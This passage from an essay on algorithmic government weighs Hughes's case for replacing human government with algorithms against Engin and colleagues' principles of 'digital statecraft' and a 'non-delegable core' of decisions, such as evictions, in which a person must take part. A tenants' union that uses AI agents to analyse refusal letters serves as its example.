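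By 2018, when he wrote, Kenyans had used an app called Ushahidi to report election fraud and violence, and Helsinki had published its council's decisions in a form that let another app alert residents. A tenants' union could do much more today, using AI agents to compare thousands of refusal letters and uncover a pattern like the one against handwritten evidence.

Engin and colleagues object to having one AI system review another, because this lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a person who can answer for the decision. The objection is strong against a ministry that checks its machine only with a second machine, but weaker against the tenants' union, whose members can read the findings and decide what to do about them. The members still need someone in government with the power to act. Otherwise the union's agents might send 10,000 objections and the ministry's agents 10,000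 replies, with nobody reading either. Hughes partly accepts this need, since his plan presupposes civil liberties and elections.

He still regards the steady replacement of human government by algorithms as desirable and inevitable. Engin and colleagues disagree. They use "digital statecraft" to mean governing digital systems well and using them to govern well, and one of its ten principles is that human judgment and machine capability are both required. This principle counts against a government that automates everything and leaves people no way to intervene, but also against one that refuses to use a system that would clearly help people. The second point is a useful correction to Livermore, because friction makes tenants wait.

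The principle does not set out how much of each a government needs. Engin and colleagues are more definite about the "non-delegable core", their term for decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that a person must help make these decisions, not just review them afterwards. An eviction would almost certainly qualify and a routine rent payment would not, so the rule excludes a fully automated government but permits a great deal of automation.

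They admit that even well-designed institutions depend on a culture in which people are willing to disagree with the machine, but do not explain how to create such a culture. Regular practice would probably help, which is another reason to keep some officers who decide claims themselves.
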